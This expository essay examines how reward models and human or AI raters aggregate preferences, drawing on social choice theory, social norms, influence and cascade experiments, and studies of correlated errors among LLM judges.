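The proof concerns an idealised case with unlimited data, in which every pair of options comes up equally often and the reward model can give each option any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version. At the best fit, no small change to an option's score can improve the fit. For the Bradley-Terry model, this means that each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one:

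$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z).$$

Here y is the option, z runs over all the options, and a comparison of an option with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, up to a constant. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so of any two options, the one with the higher Borda score must get the higher reward.

For the 60 and 40 users, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B. The prediction is wrong because a single scale cannot fit all three comparisons. All the users prefer B to C, which raises B's score, and the 40 users who put A last lower A's score.

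Whether this is a fault depends on how one thinks a company should weigh users' claims. B is a reasonable compromise because it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the worst option for 40% of users. Someone who thinks a clear majority should get its way will still object to B. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and they report the classic criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

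The result also depends on which answers happen to be in the data, which is harder to defend. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. If a reworded copy of A is added and everyone ranks it just below the original, A's total rises to 220 and B's only to 180, so A now wins although no user has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues regard this as a natural problem for reward models. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity. Most work on social choice in alignment still treats answers as unstructured alternatives, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules (2026)*, which instead studies a setting with distances between them.

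Small changes in procedure can also change the voting rule. Some developers replace the split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning (2026)* cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. However, the majority on each pair is then just that person's choice. If a random user compares A and B, the label has a 40% chance of favouring B.

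The same paper cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that, under general preferences, circular majorities become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. No set of scores can represent a circular majority. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains the assistant so that no alternative produces answers that people prefer to its own more than half the time. For the 60 and 40 users, the assistant would always choose A. If three equal groups had symmetrical circular preferences, it would choose each option a third of the time.

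None of these rules can recover how strongly people feel from simple comparisons. Suppose 60 users value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the other 40 value B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B's total value is then 940 and A's is 600. If the 60 instead value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the 40 value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8, A's total is 920 and B's is 460. Every user makes the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

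Keeping track of who made each comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison per person, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under some assumptions about preferences. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when raters answer different questions. In their dataset, some raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on these ratings and tested them on prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness ratings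 and 25% for a model trained on both. Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where the ratings conflict. When they judged answers by the bottom of that range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher for 13% of the prompts, with nearly the same accuracy on helpfulness.

A reward model can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers. In practice, the model computes scores from features that many answers share, so it can't adjust one score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that even the best-fitting model overall can therefore contradict a unanimous preference. This happens because other comparisons have more influence on how the model scores the shared features.

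### Choosing the rule openly

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, conclude that every method of training on preferences implements some collective decision rule. They list who should choose that rule as an open problem in the field. They also pass on a warning against borrowing theorems from social choice too freely, since an election has a fixed list of candidates, while an assistant has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect more data.

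Freedman proposes a system that learns a small reward model for each participant, has a panel of these models rank several candidate answers, and picks a winner by an explicitly named voting rule that outsiders can inspect and dispute. In tests with simulated people from different centuries, changing either the panel's members or the voting rule could substantially change which answer won.

Developers can also state explicitly how they will protect minorities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarises an AI model by how its choices affect people. If each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those effects, developers can search for the model with the highest total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. In the college example, such a limit could protect low-income students even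 if a developer gave richer students' interests extra weight. The method requires an estimate of each person's or group's preferences, so developers cannot apply it to a pool of anonymous comparisons.

### What people expect of one another

On Bicchieri's account, people's expectations of one another are part of what makes a social norm exist, so a norm is different from a collection of wants. An office of 1,000 workers has a norm against unasked corrections if 700 of them hold back because they believe that their colleagues never make such corrections and would think them rude.

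A count of expectations can therefore bear directly on whether there is a norm, even if all 700 people got their belief from the same staff handbook. Their beliefs are little better evidence of what colleagues really think than the handbook alone. But people act on their expectations wherever they got them, and a source that everyone knows everyone else has read is an effective way to create a norm.

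The workers' beliefs about one another may also be false. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 would privately welcome corrections, but each assumes that most colleagues would resent them. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a rule but follow it because they think others support it. Each person's silence then looks like approval to the others. The landlords misjudged one another in the same way. All of them were willing to rent to unmarried couples, but they thought only half of other landlords would.

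An assistant that learned from what these workers say in public would find overwhelming support for leaving mistakes alone. It would identify the norm correctly but misunderstand what people want, and by keeping quiet it would help confirm their mistaken belief that their colleagues don't want corrections. A private survey that asked only what workers want would show 80% support for corrections but would not reveal the norm. If the company also asks workers what they think their colleagues want, a large gap between the two sets of answers is a sign of pluralistic ignorance.

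Publishing the results could also change the norm. Once the workers learned that 80% of them would welcome corrections, many would have no reason to withhold them. A false survey might have the same effect if people believed it, so a company that publishes such figures has particular reason to make sure they are accurate.

### Wants that somebody manufactured

Critics of the wants reading can object that it rewards whoever is best at creating wants. If a company advertises corrections until 700 users want them, then cites those users as its reason for providing them, it has created its own evidence. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued similarly in 1958 that producers of consumer goods cannot justify production by the wants they create. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the desire for music and literature, and that this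 does not make those wants unimportant.

Hayek's reply shows that a want is not discredited just because it came from outside the person. But many wants depend on beliefs. Someone may want corrections only because an advertisement said that corrections halve the errors in people's work. If the figure is false, the company can tell the 700 users so and ask them again. If 500 change their minds, the other 200 claims still count in full, even though the same advertisement produced them. Where a want depends on a factual belief, the company should check the source of that belief as carefully as it would check the source of testimony.

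This test does not help if an assistant gradually changes what people value. Freedman warns that a widely used system with fixed values could hold back moral change, and proposes periodically adding new participants to the panel. Regular updates keep the system close to what people currently want, but they also follow changes that the system itself caused. To detect such changes, a company would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use the assistant.

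### Campaigns and the people who do not join them

A campaign of real, sincere users can still mislead a company. Suppose 20,000 of a company's 100,000 users want unrequested corrections to stop, and the other 80,000 want them to continue. A campaign persuades 10% of the first group to write in, while only 1% of the second group write in. The company receives 2,000 messages against corrections and 800 in favour, so 71% of the messages support a change that 20% of users want.

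Defenders of the wants reading can reply that the fault is in the sample. Each of the 2,000 writers has a legitimate claim, and discounting those claims because the writers organised would be unfair. The company's mistake would be to ignore the 97,200 users who wrote nothing.

A random sample of all 100,000 users would show that most of them want the corrections to continue. If the company knew what share of each group writes in, it could also divide each count by that share to recover the group sizes of 20,000 and 80,000. But it would usually need a random sample to learn those shares.

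The company can still learn things from the messages that a sample would miss. People who write in may care more than those who only answer a survey, although they may also have more free time or a better organiser. Some may exaggerate to get their way. They can also suggest options that the survey left out, such as a switch that lets each user decide, which might satisfy both groups.

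## How people copy one another and miscount shared sources

How reliable a majority is depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. The correlations in the examples so far are assumptions, but experimenters have measured how much people change their answers after seeing other people's, and whether they notice when several opinions come from one source.

### Estimates made after seeing other people's

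Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Switzerland to estimate quantities such as the country's population, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times and could learn the others' estimates between rounds. Their estimates grew more alike, but the group's collective error did not improve. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which made the group's answers less useful to an outsider. The students nevertheless became more confident.

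Suppose five people guess that a town has 40, 55, 70, 90 and 120 cafés, when it really has 50. Their average is 75. They see one another's guesses and revise them to 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85. The average is still 75, so it is as wrong as before. But the range of guesses no longer includes the true number, so anyone who took the narrower range as a sign of precision would rule out the right answer.

The average individual error in this example still falls a little, from 29 cafés to 25. Something similar happened in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, where groups of six guessed a proportion over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, then to 9.8. Moving towards the average usually helps people who were far from it, whether or not the average itself becomes more accurate.

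Influence can also improve a group's average. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds (2012)* argues from a mathematical model that asking whether influence is good or bad for crowds in general makes no sense, because the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the first estimates are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a related idea on data from four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. Influence that favoured a few people tended to help when some of the first estimates were far too high, as is often the case. When the estimates were more evenly spread, groups did better if everyone had similar influence.

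In their model, one randomly chosen member has extra influence, and the group's revised estimate is

$$\omega \times (\text{that member's estimate}) + (1-\omega) \times (\text{the average of all first estimates}),$$

where ω measures the extra influence. Suppose the right answer is 100, nine people guess 100 and a tenth guesses 1,100. Their average is 200. If ω is one half and the influential member is one of the nine, the revised estimate is 150, which halves the error. If it is the tenth person, the estimate is 650.

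The group therefore improves nine times in ten, but its average error stays at 100 because the rare failure is so large. The theoretical results measure how often a group gets closer to the truth, not how much closer it gets. In the experiments, however, Almaatouq and colleagues also found smaller errors when influence was concentrated and extreme guesses were common. A company that collected the ten guesses privately could take the median, which is 100.

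*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that a biased crowd can converge on a wrong answer. It proposes taking account of differences between individuals, particularly how strongly they resist moving towards other people's estimates. This should work if people who know more are harder to sway, but some people who resist are merely stubborn.

### Upvotes and song downloads

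In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how a false first vote affects a comment's ratings on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 4,049 of 101,281 comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote. The false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely, which would turn a 10% chance into about 13%, and raised final ratings by 25% on average. False downvotes had no matching effect because other users tended to correct them.

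Random assignment matters here because good comments attract early votes anyway. Without it, the effect of quality is hard to separate from that of influence, as Aral explained in MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The experiment didn't measure whether comments were true or useful, so it can't show how much accuracy fell. But the false votes were unrelated to the comments' quality, as were the extra ratings they attracted. Some of those ratings came from people who would not otherwise have voted. The effect also varied with the topic and with whether readers considered the commenter a friend or an enemy.

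*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) studied matters of taste by comparing several versions of the same music market. In two experiments, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were each assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", which all started with zero downloads, and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

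In all eight worlds of each experiment, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed more between worlds than chance differences between independent groups would explain. The best songs, as measured by popularity among independent listeners, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Both the concentration and the differences between worlds were greater in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. People may simply have been more likely to try the songs at the top, so the second experiment does not show how much their tastes changed.

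Given these results, a company that saw only one world and treated its download counts as a record of what people want could mistake an early accident for a widespread preference. This could happen even though every download was real and presumably most people wanted the songs they took. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) shows that false information can also start the process. Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' apparent popularity in a market with 12,207 participants, and most songs that falsely looked popular or unpopular became so, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Salganik and Watts (2009) also repeated the original experiment with a quite different group of participants and obtained similar results.

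### When ignoring one's own experience is rational

People can follow a crowd because they are careless or want to fit in, but rational people may do it too. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people who decide one after another have good reason to follow earlier decisions whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose users say publicly, one at a time, whether unrequested corrections help people. Each has private experience that points to the right answer with probability 0.6, and each can see the earlier answers but not the experience behind them. Each user starts by treating yes and no as equally likely, then gives the answer that is more probable given their own experience and the earlier answers. If the two are still equally probable, they go by their own experience.

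| User | Own experience suggests | Odds from earlier answers | Odds including own experience | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 1.5 | 2.25 | yes |
| 3 | no | 2.25 | 1.5 | yes |
| 4 | no | 2.25 | 1.5 | yes |
| 5 | no | 2.25 | 1.5 | yes |

The third user's experience suggests no, but the two earlier yeses outweigh it. She would have said yes whatever her experience, so the fourth user learns nothing from her answer and faces the same odds she did, as does everyone after him. All five users publicly say yes, although three of them had experience that suggested no. Even a thousand yeses in a row would multiply the odds by only 2.25.

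If the first two users disagree, their answers cancel and the third user is in the same position as the first. A cascade will have begun by the tenth user more than 97% of the time, and 31% of cascades settle on the wrong answer. If a thousand users with the same experience answered before seeing the tally, the majority would almost always be correct. Each user in a cascade gives the best answer she can, but later users can't infer her own experience from it.

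Cascades are also fragile. Someone whose information is better, and right 80% of the time, would say no if her experience pointed that way, however many people had said yes before her. In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt paid people to guess in turn which of two urns a set of private draws came from. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them. According to Richardson et al. (2025), the evidence is mixed on whether people see the danger in other people's agreement.

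Salganik and colleagues say their music market resembles a cascade but is not identical to one. Their participants could listen to a song before choosing it, and someone who likes a song is not mistaken about it.

### Counting one source several times

Copying does less harm if people who see the copies discount them. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people do this in five experiments, each with 240 American adults. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy, four predicting that it would continue to improve and one predicting that it would not. For some participants, the four optimistic articles cited four different experts, and for others they all cited the same one. A baseline group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic forecast from 0 to 100.

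| Material | Four sources: points above baseline | One source cited four times: points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Japan again, with sources recalled before rating | 14 | 11 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first three rows, the difference between four sources and one is too small to distinguish from chance. Participants were good at recognising which sources they had read, so they had not simply missed the repetition. They gave much less weight to a single witness only when the question was whether someone had seen a bear.

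In the remaining experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked participants whether articles would be more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the shared source and a third thought them equal. Even the half who preferred separate sources did not give them significantly more weight when they read the articles. This is weaker evidence of an illusion than it sounds, because the comparison involved only about 80 people. Their confidence rose by 20 points with four separate sources and 14 with one shared source, and the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for the shared source to a 15-point advantage for separate ones.

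Participants may also have had reasons for their answers. If several journalists cite the same economist, she may be the best qualified, which would make their choice informative. This is less plausible for the student essays, because the students could not have checked the claims, but they might still have picked the most persuasive source.

Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes suspected instead that participants did not see the four economists as independent, since economists often use the same data. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* reports that they repeated the Yale experiment in 2022 and told some participants that the sources had used different data and methods. Those participants found four sources more convincing than one. The same happened with 200 people who read posts about an invented election that made clear the pollsters had worked separately.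 UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that the team then repeated and extended the election study with 365 more people.

This explains why people might give four experts too little credit, but not why repeating one expert raised confidence by 11 to 13 points over the baseline. Participants in the follow-up also gave repetition some weight even when they understood the sources. Connor Desai suggests that repeated claims feel familiar, or that people take repetition as a sign of a reputable source.

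In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) had participants read four posts about each of 12 claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. In two experiments, the posts were about as persuasive when they shared one source as when they had four. The number of sources made a small difference in a third experiment, where the posters said they had formed their opinion after reading the source. When posters don't say this, ignoring whether their posts have the same source is sensible to some extent, because people often share articles that merely support what they already thought.

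People also differ in whether separate sources persuade them more than a shared one. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (2024), Alister, Ransom and colleagues analysed 75 people who each judged 60 claims. Nearly all shifted their judgements further when four posts agreed than when the posts split two against two, typically by 23 points. On average, the shift was only 2 points larger when the agreeing posts came from separate sources than when they shared one. But 22% of participants were more persuaded by separate sources and 8% by a shared one, in both cases by about 9 points, while the rest showed no clear preference. Alister and colleagues found the same three groups among 78 American adults in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025).

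Most of these studies used only four or five posts. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. The first few supporting posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, posts citing new experts continued to raise it, but posts citing the same expert did not. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with posts against the crops. So people may notice a shared source once the repetition becomes obvious, although both experiments used the same topic and showed the posts one after another.

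Repetition is harder to track in an ordinary news feed, where other items separate the repeats. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio (2024) mixed repeated headlines with others in three experiments with 718 participants. People rated repeated headlines as truer than new ones, and it made no difference whether one user had shared a headline three times or three users had shared it once each. Pillai and Fazio propose that repetition makes an idea easier to process, and that people take this ease as a sign of truth.

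People can also recognise that independent sources are more valuable and still fail to give them more weight. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire. After one expert had reported arson, most preferred to hear next from an expert who had not seen that report. Yet they changed their minds no more after an independent expert's report than after one from an expert who had seen the first report. The design may partly explain this, because everyone read the dependent report first and then had to imagine that they had not. In an earlier study, *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (2020), Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people did trust several sources less after learning that the sources shared a background, such as a poor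 school.

Most of these experiments have no exact answer for how confident participants should have been. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, reports one that has an exact answer. Participants estimated an unknown number from computers' reports, and knew how each report was produced. In the simple version, computers A, B, C and D each reported a separate estimate. In the other version, A still reported its own estimate, but B, C and D each reported the average of their own estimate and A's.

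Suppose A's estimate is 200 and the other three are 100. The right answer is their average, 125. In the second version the reports read 200, 150, 150 and 150. A participant who averages these gets 162.5, because A's estimate now has a weight of five eighths instead of a quarter. To undo this, the participant must double each of the last three reports and subtract 200. Many participants did not correct for the repetition, though others did. The main difficulty was noticing the problem, since most participants had the mathematical skill to correct for it, and drawing their attention to the separate estimates behind the reports had a large effect.

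### From these participants to an assistant's raters

None of these experiments studied people whose ratings train an AI system, so a developer could not use a figure such as the 32% from the news site to correct its own data. How closely the experiments resemble training also depends on whether users see other people's ratings. Votes on a public forum resemble the votes on comments in Muchnik's experiment. A user who chooses privately between two answers sees no tally, so they cannot join a cascade.

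But repetition may have shaped the beliefs she brings with her. If she has read the same expert's claim in four articles, she may prefer the answer that agrees with it. One source can then be overcounted twice, first when she treats the four articles as separate support and again when the reward model treats her choice as independent of other readers' choices. Suppose the share of users who prefer that answer matched average confidence in the first Yale experiment, which was about 57% at baseline and 70% after four articles citing one expert. The fitted score gap would triple, from about 0.28 to 0.85, although the users had no more sources than before.

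The staff who interpret the ratings could make the same mistake. Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that showing them both the total and the sources users relied on would help.

The experiments provide less evidence about values. Some of the 60 claims that Alister and colleagues used were pure preferences, such as whether flying is a better superpower than invisibility. Agreement among the posts also shifted people's views on these, but less than on claims with a checkable answer. The researchers found no sign that the type of claim changed how much separate sources mattered. Preferences also have no correct answer against which to judge the shift. Salganik and colleagues could compare each world with the independent listeners, but a difference was not necessarily a mistake, because someone who downloads a hit to talk about it with friends has a good reason to follow the download count.

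*Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports five studies in which people learned how a conference had changed other citizens' opinions on various policies. They received no new information about the policies' merits, yet their own opinions shifted on several of them. The paper presents this as an inexpensive way to spread the benefits of careful discussion. Whether it does so depends on how well the conference informed its members, which the people who followed their lead had not seen for themselves.

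## What happens when users answer through the same AI models

Users who choose between two answers in private can still ask a chatbot which one is better. If a thousand users do this and submit the chatbot's choice, the company receives a thousand choices that may reflect only one opinion. The chatbot is then a shared source, like the article about unasked corrections, except that users can pass on its opinion without having read or believed anything themselves.

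Answers can come through AI models with varying amounts of human involvement. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who get AI help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and AI agents that hold accounts on a survey platform and work with no human involved. Developers also deliberately leave people out when they use panels of models as raters.

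### How often AI supplies the answers

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched 408 people's ChatGPT histories with records of the studies they took part in on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants. Most estimates of AI use rely on what people admit or on unreliable detectors. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it on a study at least once. But only 1% of their 712,930 submissions used its help, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions included opinions, preferences or other subjective answers. The true rate could be higher, since three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, or lower, since the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

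AI use can be far more common on other platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific (four out of 50) and 84% on Mechanical Turk, based on copying and pasting and on what participants admitted. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that repeatedly saw evident AI answers, in up to 45% of submissions. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and about a third of them cited high similarity between different workers' answers as a sign.

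Studies disagree about how many survey respondents are fully automated. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and detected agents among 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The detected agents looked more like scripted bots than language models. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its AI-detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded the first study and supplied its detection tool, which outsiders cannot examine.

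These figures come mostly from paid research participants. People who are using an assistant for their own work and have to pick one of two answers have less reason to ask another chatbot first.

The effect on a count depends on how many users answer through the same model. Suppose that in the survey about corrections, every user who gets AI help passes on the same model's answer, and that the model and the other users are each right 60% of the time. If 8% of 1,000 users copy the model, the majority is still right more than 99.9% of the time, because the copiers are well below the one-sixth threshold in Boland's model. If 84% copy it, the majority is right only when the model is. Even at 8%, the company could badly misjudge the strength of its evidence. The 80 copied answers together should multiply the odds by 1.5, but if the company treated them as independent, it would multiply the odds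 by more than 100 trillion.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Users consult different chatbots, which would help if the chatbots made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked whether they do, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

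Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Pairs from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and other shared features. If that pattern continues, better chatbots will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch by asking a second chatbot.

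Shared errors also distort grading when one model judges another's answers. If both choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Such marking has become common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 research papers on systems that generate text. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers used models as judges. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation, and only 16% of that year's papers reported checking model judges against people. These figures cover evaluation in published research, so they do not show how often companies train assistants on models' judgments.

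### Nine judges

Developers often use AI judges from several companies, hoping that their errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors cancel in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

The main task was language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. Each sample had equal shares of items with low, moderate and high disagreement. The label that most of the 100 people chose counted as correct.

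For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges. On the main dataset, MNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. The formula for the effective number then gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

SNLI is a similar task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judge picks the better of two hypotheses. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. Of the four, RewardBench is the closest to the comparisons that train a reward model.

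| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation between models | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of the nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Effective number of ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 | – |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
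| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The predictions come from simulations in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently. For the language-inference tasks, Kohli simulated easy, medium and hard items separately, because even independent judges tend to fail on the same hard items. On MNLI, these differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the 22-point shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so the effect of items that are easy for people but hard for language models still counts towards the unexplained part.

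All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63% of the items where the judges disagreed.

Kohli built the human panels in the table by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100, so they are not real groups of people and are slightly larger than the model panel. Size makes little difference, since by the same formula nine human labels would have effective numbers of about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. A bigger problem is that the people's own majority defined the correct answer. AlphaNLI has only two options, so a randomly drawn person is never more than 50% likely to be wrong on an item, whereas all nine models can be wrong together. This makes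 human errors look less correlated than they might against an outside standard.

### Why more judges and new weights hardly helped

With a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of judges can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join. Five judges already had an average effective number of 1.96, so the last four added only 0.22. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote, by up to 1.3 percentage points.

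Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated. The effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93 when Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, and to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason step by step. Rewording the instructions barely changed it.

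Kohli then tried to improve how the votes were combined. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's errors from the votes alone, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI and closed about a tenth of the shortfall on AlphaNLI. Giving more accurate judges more weight gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

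At least one judge was right on 95% of the MNLI items, but no judge was right on more than 72%. The judge with the right answer changed from item to item, and a fixed set of weights cannot adjust to that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but their majority answer was right on 84%, less than the best model's 91%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

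Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is too strong. Using only the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have closed nearly half the shortfall, though it requires enough correct answers to identify that judge. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also reports that giving less weight to models whose errors depend on other models' errors yields higher accuracy than either a simple majority or weights based on accuracy alone.

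### How much disagreement to expect

Someone who asks several chatbots the same question sees only how many give each answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should split on a yes-or-no question, with at least two on each side.

As the panel grows, a correct majority and a split both become almost certain. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits 61% of the time. Which of the two approaches certainty faster depends on the advisers' accuracy, p. Each additional adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)), and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. These factors are equal when

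$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)} = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{4}{5}.$$

When advisers' accuracy is below 80%, a large enough panel is more likely to be split than to have a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, a split first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with 14 advisers. A split panel can still have a correct majority, so a split does not mean the majority is wrong, but a narrow margin should lower our confidence in it.

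Too little disagreement can be the more worrying result. Kohli's nine judges were each right about 68% of the time on MNLI. If they had been independent, they would all have agreed on about 3% of items, but they all agreed on 32%. Part of the excess arises because some items are easy for every model, so Sasahara and colleagues would treat a lack of disagreement as evidence of dependence only after adjusting for difficulty and for differences in accuracy.

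### Opinions and edited drafts

All these measurements of error require a correct answer, and it is debatable whether a majority label is correct. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Such readings can't fully explain the low effective number, because it was just as low on RewardBench, where the correct choices did not come from a vote.

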